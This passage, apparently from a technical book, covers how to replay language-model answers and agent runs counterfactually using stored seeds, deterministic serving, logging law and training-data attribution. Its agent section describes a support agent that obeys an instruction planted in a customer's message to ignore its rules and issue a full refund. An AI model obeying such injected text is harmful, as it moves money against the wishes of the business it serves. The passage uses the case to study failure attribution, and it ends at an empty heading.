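In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 350 answers of 512 tokens each twice, first one at a time and then on a server handling other traffic. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. But after the first different token, they rarely matched again for more than a short stretch.

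If a replay under X=1 doesn't reproduce the logged answer, a different answer under X=0 may come from rounding rather than the instruction.

### Checking an answer against its seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", to check whether a provider really runs the model it advertises. The same method can show whether a log is good enough for a replay. It requires the weights, the context, the seed and the sampler code:

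1. Feed the prompt and the logged answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the scores for every position.
2. At each position, regenerate the Gumbel noise from the seed and add it to the scores.
3. Compare the token with the largest sum to the token in the log. If they differ, measure the gap between their sums.

The first step uses the logged text, so a mismatch at one position does not affect the next. In tests on three open models, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Small gaps suggest rounding, while many large ones suggest a wrong model, seed or setting. After about 300 tokens, the method reliably recognised a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits.

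Even when 98 percent of tokens match, a replay may often fail to reproduce a whole answer. If each token independently had a 2 percent chance of differing, the replay would reproduce only about 13 percent of 100-token answers exactly.

However, a replay can be conclusive without matching at every token. In the draw of Gumbel noise shown earlier, "four" beat the next-highest token by 0.61 under X=1, and "none" won by 0.47 under X=0. In the "know" and "have" example, rounding moved the gap between the two tokens by about 0.12 on the same scale. An error that size would not have changed either winner. If the text before the dose also matched, the team could conclude that the instruction made the difference at this token.

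The check also makes a log harder to forge. A company that rewrote a harmful answer after an accident would need a text that agrees with the seeded noise at nearly every position. This protection works only if the company recorded the seed somewhere it could not alter later. Another kind of check stores compact fingerprints of the network's internal activity. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these show that the model could have processed a text, but not that the sampler produced it.

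The paper also bears on the dispute about couplings. It states that most modern inference engines, the programs that run language models on servers, use Gumbel-max sampling because it is efficient on GPUs. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, is one of them. Some other software, such as Hugging Face's, divides an interval instead. When the engine's code is available, the coupling doesn't have to be assumed, because anyone can use the code to determine which token the same noise would select under each instruction. For the pharmacy, the probability of necessity of the token "four" would then be a single value instead of a range from 0.67 to 1.

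The statement about most engines is weak evidence about closed services, because outsiders cannot inspect their samplers. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Some versions involve extra random choices, which the log would also have to cover.

A sampler can also malfunction. The paper describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept the sampler from picking the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Replaying such a session with the repaired sampler would not show what the faulty one would have written under another instruction, so the log must record the exact version of the code that ran.

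### Making the server repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of other users' traffic by rewriting the server's basic routines, called kernels, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, then 42 after the lab improved one kernel.

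The developers of SGLang, another open-source engine, built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that their deterministic mode is about 34 percent slower on average. The mode accepts a separate seed for each request and computes the Gumbel noise from that seed, so a log of seeds also records the coupling.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, list everything an answer depends on in one formula:

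y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here y is the answer, x is the prompt and s is the seed. M is the model's code and weights, and D is the deployment, including the engine version and GPU type. T is a set of fixed kernel choices, and B is the state of the batch. Serving is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y.

This formula is the structural equation for the answer. With B eliminated, a developer who stores s and keeps M, D and T unchanged can compute the answer to any other prompt under the same noise.

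Removing B completely is difficult. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two versions of one key kernel. They varied the batch, how the engine divided up the prompt, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four showed differences in every kind of test. A small difference in scores may or may not change a token.

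Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a computer-checked proof that its scores depend only on the text so far. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

A deterministic mode usually slows down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. The batch produced 415 tokens per second in deterministic mode and 931 in normal mode. Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911. It generates all tokens at full speed. For requests marked as needing reproducible answers, it then rechecks the tokens in groups of fixed size and redoes any that differ.

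That saving depends on knowing in advance which requests will matter, but a safety team finds out only afterwards which answers were harmful. To investigate accidents, a provider would have to make every session reproducible, or at least every session on a dangerous subject. Even when all requests needed reproducible answers, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline tests and 6 percent slower in the other.

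Other recent systems also try to keep the standard kernels. *CoRun* (2026) uses scheduling and padding, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and layout of the batch. Detent keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. On two larger models spread over several GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving. On the same models, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. If these results hold in commercial use, speed will no longer be a strong argument against reproducible serving.

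More precise 32-bit arithmetic is an alternative, but Yuan and colleagues found that it doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It needs about a third less memory than full 32-bit computation, and with it fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed between setups.

None of these methods works retroactively. If the original session ran in normal mode, replays run in a deterministic mode will match each other, but not necessarily the logged answer.

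The log must also identify the hardware, because outputs can differ between types of GPU. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that lets others rerun its answers. Every output matched exactly in 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs, but no outputs matched between the H100 and the older A100. The service therefore records the GPU type, the driver version, an identifier for the complete software package, the decoding settings and the seed. It can also record a cryptographic hash of any outside documents the model read. A hash can later prove that a document is the right one, but it cannot restore a deleted document.

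### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. The list covers the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not mention seeds, samplers or model versions.

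According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for companies that use a high-risk system.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the AI Act after delays in preparing technical standards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. A shop's chatbot does not clearly belong to either group, so the pharmacy may never have to keep such a log.

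Even for a high-risk system, a company could plausibly comply with Article 12 without storing enough for a replay. A record of events that helps a regulator notice recurring problems may correspond to the first row of the table. An investigator needs the data in the second row to resample a session, and the article does not explicitly require companies to log that data.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, regulates how an injured person can prove a claim. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

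Article 10 adds presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

- If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

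The directive does not require anyone to create the records needed for a replay, and a seed that nobody stored is not at the defendant's disposal. But the presumptions give a company some reason to store it. If a court has found the pharmacy's instruction defective and presumes that it caused the dangerous answer, a replay that also gives "four" under X=0 would be strong evidence against that presumption. A replay that gives "none" would support the claimant, so a company that expects bad results might prefer not to store seeds.

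These presumptions determine who loses when the counterfactual question is left unanswered. They also cover the step from the chatbot's answer to the injury, which no record of the software can reproduce.

A company could lawfully delete its logs long before a claim arrives. The AI Act requires it to keep them for at least six months, while the directive generally gives claimants three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

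### Storage and privacy

The records for a replay take up little space if the provider keeps the weights. Each session needs one number for the seed, and a context of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token. Storing every token probability would be wasteful because the provider could recompute them. They would take up 128 megabytes for an answer of 500 tokens, given a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability.

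Activity fingerprints are much smaller. Karvonen and colleagues report that earlier methods used 5 to 20 bytes per token. Their version could detect a subtle change in numerical precision with less than half a byte per token when both sides used the same type of GPU. In the hardest case, with different GPUs and the strictest accuracy target, it needed 30 bytes per token.

Keeping old models and machines is a larger burden. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format, but one copy serves every session that used it. Hardware is harder to preserve, and since no outputs matched between the A100 and the H100, an exact replay several years later might require GPUs that the provider has replaced. An approximate replay on newer machines could still settle cases in which the decisive tokens scored far above the alternatives.

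Privacy is the more serious problem, and it arises as soon as a company stores full contexts. The customer's question about sleeping tablets and wine is health information, and the chatbot's memory may contain much more. The seed adds no personal information. Reproducible serving helps privacy in one respect, because the provider can replay a session without storing the other customers' requests from the same batch.

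Alves and colleagues describe a service that publishes each request and answer in encrypted form. Several parties hold parts of the key, and when somebody disputes an answer, they release them only to an approved program on protected hardware. This limits who can read the log, but customers have to trust the hardware and the key holders not to collude.

A company that encrypts the conversations must also decide how long to keep them. It could delete most contexts after a few weeks and keep only those that customers or automatic checks flag as harmful. That would protect most customers' privacy, but if an injury came to light a year later and nobody had flagged the session, the context would be gone and the seed would be useless without it.

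## Finding the step that caused an agent's failure

An agent is a language model that works through many steps, using tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

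Each result becomes part of the context for the next decision:

context → action → tool result → longer context → next action → …

The developer can store the sampler's noise, but tool results also contain noise from websites, people and other programs. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists the state of outside services as one reason nobody can faithfully rerun an earlier run. A log records only how the outside world responded to the actions the agent took. If a different instruction would have led the agent to search for something else, somebody has to run that search with the outside world as it was during the original run, or simulate it.

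### Reading the transcript

Many methods avoid reruns by having a person or another language model read the transcript and name the decisive step. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, the first such methods named the labelled step in 25.5 and 8.8 percent of cases on its two parts. Later methods score higher, but a high score can mean little. In tests reported in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a rule that always names the last step, without reading the transcript, matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time.

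They also replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents and looked for a step after which the agent could no longer complete the task. Only 66 runs (11.1 percent) had one. In most of the others, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible. Giving up can still be a but-for cause of the failure, since the agent might have succeeded by continuing, but looking for the step that made success impossible won't find it.

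### How Causal Agent Replay works

Causal Agent Replay treats the run as a structural causal model. For each step it records the full state from which the model decided (system prompt, tool descriptions and message history), the action and the tool's result. The developer supplies a function that scores the finished run from 0 to 1. To test a step, the software does the following:

1. Rebuild the recorded state before that step, keeping all earlier actions and results.
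2. Intervene on the step.
3. Let the agent continue, making every later decision afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the share of bad outcomes with what happened in the original run.

The tool can intervene at a step in five ways: redraw the action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. It scores steps by redrawing the action. Suppose it redraws the decision to pay, and 30 of 100 continuations end in a refund. The original run ended in a refund, so the decision gets an effect of 70 percentage points, the difference between 100% and 30%.

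The order lookup would get about the same score, because redrawing it also gives the agent a new chance to make the decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, and calls it the point of commitment because redrawing later steps no longer prevents the failure. In the refund example this would be the decision, if the tool call follows almost automatically. But with more reruns, smaller effects become distinguishable from zero, so the rule may select a later step.

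Redrawing a decision also shows no effect if the agent would always make the same choice. If the planted instruction worked every time, for example, every redrawn decision would be a refund. The developer would have to use one of the other interventions to change the customer's message instead.

### Two mistakes that only cause harm together

Redrawing one step at a time gives misleading results for failures that need two mistakes. Shah tested this with an artificial program in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, each with probability 0.3, and a third step is irrelevant. In the run studied, both steps went wrong. Redrawing the first also redraws the second, so harm recurs with probability 0.09, a reduction of 0.91. Redrawing only the second reduces the probability of harm by 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing everything lowers the probability of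 harm by only 0.91.

For such cases the tool estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. It fixes the steps at their actual actions one at a time in random order, and averages how much each step raises the probability of harm. The first step raises it from 0.09 to 0.30 if fixed before the second step, and from 0.30 to 1 if fixed after it. The average increase is 0.455, and the second step gets the same value. The tool estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps, with a total of 0.909.

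In the other test, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the tool correctly selected it. These two artificial programs are the only cases with a known answer on which Shah tested the tool. In a demonstration on the support agent, it identified the decision to pay as the cause, but the agent's tools were simulated and always behaved reproducibly. The method does not cover tools with real side effects.

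The tool measures replay fidelity by the action-match rate, which is how often the rerun agent repeats its recorded actions. The paper gives no figure for this rate. Shah observes that a model replays exactly when it runs on a local machine and handles one request at a time with a fixed seed, and that hosted models do not.

### Fresh noise or the original noise

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compares this way of scoring steps with one that keeps the original noise in all later steps. The comparison uses an artificial four-step run. The first three steps are tosses of a fair coin that give 0 or 1. The fourth, a tool call, copies the second step's value with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns the opposite value. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth values. In the run under study, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows how much redrawing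 each step changes the outcome on average.

| Step | Later steps get fresh noise | Later steps keep their noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second (retrieves a document) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Fourth (acts on the document) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Rerunning the agent with fresh noise gives the irrelevant first step the same score as the retrieval, because redrawing that step also redraws the retrieval's outcome. Both irrelevant steps score zero when the original noise is reused. Mahale calls only the second method a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

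Causal Agent Replay therefore estimates the effects of interventions from a restored state, not Pearl's counterfactuals. Its results take account of everything that happened before the step but discard the randomness that followed it. The two agree only if that later randomness does not affect the outcome.

In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always selected the tool call, but in 52 of them the retrieval had the largest effect when the original noise was kept. Mahale considers both answers defensible. The outcome became settled at the tool call, while the retrieval had the most effect on it. Anyone who reports a cause has to say which of these they looked for.

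Keeping the noise can also hide a step's influence. In about one run in ten, the noise makes the tool call do the opposite of the retrieval. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever the retrieval does, so the retrieval's effect is zero, even though it would change the outcome by 0.25 if we held the tool call fixed. Zero is the correct answer to the but-for question, because a different retrieval would have left the outcome unchanged, though Mahale treats it as a failure of the measure. It would be a mistake to conclude that the retrieval played no part. The but-for test can lead to the same mistake when two causes are each sufficient.

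Shah left this version for later work because it is hard to share noise between two runs whose contexts have diverged. Mahale proposes computing each random number from the run, the step and the repetition, so that one extra call does not shift all the later numbers. The second proposal is a maximal coupling, which picks the same token in both runs as often as the probabilities allow. For the sleeping-tablet answer, the two runs would match 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under the first interval sampler. Maximal coupling helps estimate effects precisely, but it shows what the deployed agent would have done only if the agent's sampler used the same coupling.

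### Restoring the environment

Even an exact copy of the recorded environment can behave differently from the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a test on 24 saved states of an environment in which tool calls fail at random. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model to isolate the environment's noise. The restored copies were identical to the saved states, and the program started from the same seed, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 percent of calls failed, and in 20 when 20 percent failed.

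The saved states did not include the random number generator's position. Once the researchers saved and restored it, all 24 continuations matched the original run. Five copies of the same state had always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. Checking the final grade would not have revealed it either, because the program retried failed calls until they succeeded. Detecting such an error requires comparing the replay with the original run step by step.

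Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise Causal Agent Replay and similar methods for not publishing a measured match rate of this kind. They also repeated a few requests to a hosted model, using the same seed, and none of the four comparable calls gave the same answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids hidden noise by simulating an online shop's back office with deterministic tools. Thirteen language models each read 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The software restored the state before that action, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also replayed the agent's own action and let the agent continue.

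An agent may recover by luck, so the placebo picks a step at random and replays the agent's own action. Under the placebo, 27.7 percent of continuations succeeded. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though its lead over the other models was not statistically significant. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. For most of the models that rewrote it, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five under the placebo. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and all five of its continuations failed, although three of five succeeded under the placebo.

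Both arms use fresh sampling noise, so the comparison measures an average effect from the restored state. The earlier bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) can convert this average into a claim about the original run. If the email led to failure 80 percent of the time and its replacement never did, PN would be 1, but five continuations are too few to establish those rates. Canale and Soulis also note that a successful repair may not correct the earliest cause. If an agent skipped a memo early on, an action that makes it read the memo much later may still prevent the failure.

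*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser standard. A language model writes several corrections of a step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them rescues the run. If a run has a 20 percent chance of recovering by itself, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of five useless corrections will appear to rescue it.

More reruns reduce random error, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. If a supplier has raised its prices since the original run, every rerun will use the wrong price. Mahale therefore proposes that the log include any outside data a tool read and when it read them. Each tool should also declare whether it is safe to rerun, so that an investigation doesn't send the refund again.

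### Had the user expressed a different intent

When nobody can restore the environment, its noise can still be inferred. In the 5G experiment described earlier, Farzaneh and colleagues ask what the agent would have reported had the operator expressed a different intent. Their method applies Pearl's three steps to the agent and the network together:

1. Edit the operator's request.
2. Take the agent's Gumbel noise from storage, and infer the network's noise from its measured performance.
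3. Replay the agent with the new request and the old noise to get its new configuration of the network.
4. Run a simulator of the network with that configuration and the inferred noise.
5. Replay the agent's report on the simulated results, again with its old noise.

To infer the noise in step 2, the researchers ran the simulator many times with known noise and trained a neural network to estimate the noise from the configuration and the results. The network outputs a probability distribution over noise values, so the method can produce several answers for one episode.

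Inferring the noise reduced the average error from 0.33 to 0.15 for throughput and from 0.60 to 0.35 for delay, relative to a third method in their comparison that used the same simulator but drew fresh noise. GPT-4 also compared the written reports with the true counterfactual report in 100 cases. It chose the report based on inferred noise in 92 cases, the one from a fresh run of the emulator in 8, and the one from the simulator with fresh noise in none.

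The simulator's quality also matters. The errors fell as the researchers made its radio channel more realistic, but some error remained even when the channel behaved like the emulator's, because the method still had to infer the noise.

The method can express the remaining uncertainty by returning a set of reports. The researchers choose a tolerated failure rate, such as 10 percent, and use cases with known answers to decide which reports to keep and when to stop generating them. With high probability over the choice of these calibration cases, the set then contains an acceptable report in at least 90 percent of new cases. This guarantee is an average over cases like those used for calibration, so it doesn't show that the set for a particular accident contains the truth.

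Calibration also requires true counterfactuals, which nobody can obtain from a real network or a real customer. Even an emulator rerun with the same seed may not produce them, because some of the edits changed the number of phones on the network, which could assign the same random numbers to different events.

### Keeping the meaning instead of the tokens

In the earlier bear and lion example from Pona and colleagues, the same option number meant different things in the two scenes. The table adds invented probabilities.

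| Option | With the bear | With the lion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Face it (0.4) | Act cautiously (0.3) |
| 2 | Hide (0.4) | Face it (0.5) |
| 3 | Run away (0.2) | Act cautiously (0.2) |

The agent hid from the bear by choosing option 2. When the lion replaces the bear, 2 has the largest relative increase in probability of the three numbers. Counterfactual stability therefore guarantees that replaying the Gumbel noise would make the agent choose 2 again, which now means facing the lion.

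Abstract counterfactuals carry over the category of the action, here "cautious", instead of its number. The method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the category from the observed situation and category.
2. Use that noise to compute the probability of each category in the new situation.
3. Translate categories back into actions. Within a category, each action keeps its usual relative probability in the new situation, weighted by how well it fits the category.

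In symbols, with s′ for the new situation, y′ for a category and a′ for an action, the third step uses

P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) · P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′)

and then averages over the categories from step 2.

The probability of caution falls from 0.6 with the bear to 0.5 with the lion. If Gumbel noise selects the category, a cautious agent therefore stays cautious with probability 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Options 1 and 3 split this probability 3 to 2, which gives them 0.50 and 0.33. The agent faces the lion with probability 0.17, compared with 0.5 for an agent we know nothing about.

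Pona and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text adventures in which annotators have labelled actions for harms such as injury or deception. For this dataset they present only individual scenes. In one, the agent had chosen an option that caused physical harm. Their method raised the probability of other harmful actions in the new scene, while token-level replay raised the probability of whichever action had the same number as the original choice.

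The other two datasets are the short biographies described earlier and Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For the Reddit comments, the last token of the prompt was changed. Both datasets allowed a count of how often the most probable category after the change differed from the original one, and the table shows the results.

| Text and model | Source of the categories | Abstract counterfactuals | Token-level noise |
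| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | Labelled professions | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | Labelled emotions | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Labelled emotions | 5% | 37% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 67% |

As with the professions, the method's advantage follows from its design. This advantage can't show that the counterfactuals are true, because there is no record of what a "cautious" agent would have done.

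### Who chooses the categories

In the tests on professions and emotions, the categories came from human labels, and the researchers trained classifiers on them. The classifiers scored 0.85 for professions but only 0.63 for emotions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the remaining tests, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read a sample of the texts, invented a list of topics and assigned each text to one.

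The choice of categories can change who gets the blame. In the sleeping-tablet example, suppose one analyst sorts the answers into harmful ("four") and harmless ("one" and "none"). Gumbel noise on the category then gives a PN of 0.67, the same as Gumbel noise on the tokens. Suppose a second analyst sorts them into answers that permit tablets ("one" and "four") and answers that don't ("none"). The probability of the first category falls from 0.9 under X=1 to 0.6 under X=0, so the answer stays in that category with probability 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. "Four" has a sixth of the category's probability under X=0, so it recurs with probability 0.67/6, or 0.11, and PN is 0.89.

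Both analysts used the same log, model and kind of noise, and neither set of categories is unreasonable. If the pharmacy could choose the categories after seeing the harmful answer, it would have good reason to prefer the first set.

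## Whether other training data would have changed the answer

All the methods so far keep the chatbot's weights fixed. Suppose the company that trained the pharmacy's model finds a forum post in the model's training data that recommends four sleeping tablets after a bottle of wine. Would the chatbot have recommended four tablets if it had not been trained on that post? To find out, someone has to work out what weights training would have produced without the post, and then what the chatbot would have answered with those weights.

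### Training as a causal model

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and measures how badly the model predicts them, which engineers call the loss. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With θ for the weights, step t is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · Σ ∇ℓₙ(θₜ)

where the sum runs over the B examples in the batch. ∇ℓₙ is the gradient of example n's loss, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training and answering together amount to two structural equations:

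- θ = T(D, S, O, R)
- A = g(θ, C, U)

D is the training data, S the starting weights, O the order in which the batches use the examples, and R the rounding errors of the hardware. A is the answer, C the context and U the sampler's noise. The counterfactual replaces D with D∖z, the data without the post z, and keeps everything else:

A* = g(T(D∖z, S, O, R), C, U)

If the company had stored S, O, R and U, this expression would have a single value. The finished weights determine what the model computes under another instruction. When the question is about training data, however, the weights are themselves a result of the training noise, and they do not determine what the same noise would have produced from other data.

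Comparing existing models that did and did not learn from the post would be confounded by a hidden common cause, since a data filter that lets in this post probably lets in hundreds like it. Retraining avoids this confounding because the researcher decides exactly what to leave out. It still leaves the coupling unknown, because training without the post could have produced many different models and nobody knows which one corresponds to this run's noise.

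### Why an exact rerun is rarely possible

A rerun costs as much as the original training, and the company would need a separate one for every document it suspects. Each rerun would also have to reproduce the rounding in the original training. Training involves long sums like those that made answers differ between servers, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference in rounding can grow.

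Even with perfect records, removing an example changes what "the same order" means. Suppose the software processes six examples in the batches AB, CD and EF, and we remove C.

| Rule | New batches |
| --- | --- |
| Leave C's place empty | AB, D, EF |
| Close the gap | AB, DE, F |
| Shuffle the remaining five with the old seed | For example EB, AF, D |

Each rule defines a different counterfactual. The first is closest to Pearl's procedure, because every other example keeps its place and the update equation loses only one term. Closing the gap changes every later batch, much as one extra word shifted all the later tokens onto different noise. The length of training also needs a rule. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) keeps the number of steps the same whatever is removed, so the remaining examples appear slightly more often.

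### Retraining without the document

Leave-one-out retraining trains the model again without one example and compares the two results:

influence of z = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D∖z))

Here m is any measurement of the finished model, such as the probability that the chatbot writes "four" in the customer's context. If the second run uses new starting weights and a new order, the difference in m includes both the effect of the example and random variation between runs.

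Luck alone can change a model's answers substantially. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 1.56 million examples and picked 50 facts that it had learned. They then retrained it eight times on the same data with new random seeds. On average, the new models got only 86 percent of the 50 facts right. So if the company retrained once without the forum post and the dangerous answer disappeared, the post might still have been irrelevant.

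Retraining many models measures an average effect, as the pharmacy's trial did, so it can only put bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) for the deployed model. If 40 of 100 models trained with the post recommend four tablets, and 36 of 100 trained without it do, PN is between 0.1 and 1.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They start from the finished weights and calculate how the point of lowest loss would move if the example counted for slightly less. Extending that slope to full removal gives

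θ(D∖z) ≈ θ(D) + (1/N) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

N is the number of training examples. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average loss curves around the finished weights. Where the loss curves steeply, the same push moves the weights less. We get the change in a measurement m by multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of m.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. Fitting it to the numbers 2, 4 and 12 by minimising half the squared distance to each sets the weight to their average, 6. The gradient for the number 12 is 6 − 12 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 12 moves the weight by −6/3 = −2, to 4. Refitting the model to 2 and 4 gives 3. The formula underestimates the change because it approximates removal as a small adjustment, but removing 12 takes away a third of the data.

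The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training reached it, and that H has an inverse. Large networks have many low points, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) calls full convergence unrealistic. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it. Two widely used methods are EK-FAC, which splits the matrix into blocks, and TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection.

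If the assumptions held, every training run on the same data would end at the same weights, and the counterfactual for this model would equal the average over runs. Since they do not hold, it is unclear whether the formula estimates the counterfactual for this model or the average.

Unrolled differentiation has a clearer target. It follows one training run and calculates how slightly reducing the example's weight would have changed each step, with the starting parameters and batches held fixed. Among the methods that avoid retraining, it comes closest to Pearl's procedure, though it too measures a slope instead of the full effect of removing the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its result after long training approaches the influence formula at the minimum the run reached, plus a remainder. This remainder depends on the run's history and lies in directions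 along which the loss is flat. For a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 90 percent late in training, and the remainder hardly affected the outputs.

This makes it reasonable to use influence functions to estimate how this particular model would have answered without the example, but only if removing the example would have changed the training run slightly. If removing it would have led training to a different minimum of the loss, neither method would detect that.

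### Attribution to a distribution of models

Some methods involve training hundreds of models on random subsets of the data and recording a measurement from each. Researchers then fit an equation that predicts the measurement by starting from a constant and adding a fixed amount for each example in the subset. The amount for the forum post estimates how much the post raises the probability of "four" on average, over both training noise and the choice of other documents. It does not estimate the post's effect on the deployed model. The linear datamodelling score, a common test of attribution methods, also uses retrained models to check whether a method correctly ranks subsets by their average effect.

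Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a random draw of one model from a distribution that depends on the data. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example. They measure this difference by the change in the average output, the change in the output's variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest typical change that turns one distribution into the other.

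These measures can pick out different examples. In a regression problem with one input, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing the point next to it shifted the average only modestly but made the prediction vary much more between training runs. On the concrete data, the researchers ranked random subsets by their effect on the average and, separately, by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8 percent, about what chance would produce. A document could therefore make the frequency of a dangerous answer vary much more between training runs while barely changing its average.

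The approach also explains why influence estimates often fail to predict the result of leave-one-out retraining. The correlation between the predictions and individual retrained networks was close to zero, but it approached 90 percent when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds for each removed example. Removing an example had a real effect, but it was tiny compared with the variation between runs. These experiments used small networks trained on the concrete data and on images of handwritten digits, and nobody could train a large language model hundreds of times for each document.

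Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that attribution should aim to match the distribution of retrained models rather than any exact model. That is a sensible aim for a company choosing data for its next model, but it doesn't answer the customer's question, because the distributions with and without the post do not determine the coupling between individual runs. If half of all training runs produce a chatbot that recommends four tablets, with or without the post, all three measures are zero. The post might still have changed the answer in every run, as in the coin-guessing game. The Wasserstein distance uses the pairing of models that makes the changes smallest, so it gives only a lower limit on how much individual runs changed.

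In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) ask how much a group of training images, such as those in one artistic style, contributed to one image generated by a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. They call this a counterfactual but explain that they mean a comparison of models trained with and without the group, not a counterfactual about a single case in a structural causal model.

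The ground truth is a model retrained without the group of training data in question. The method approximates this with machine unlearning, which continues training the finished model so that it loses what it learned from that group and keeps the rest. It then compares how well the original and unlearned models account for the image. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, this was about 100 times faster than retraining.

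The same comparison would be useful for the pharmacy. If leaving the forum out of the training data lowered the probability of "four" as much as changing the instruction did, PN for that token would again be at least 0.67. This bound takes the model trained without the forum as given, but another such training run might have produced a different probability.

### What happens when researchers remove the suspects

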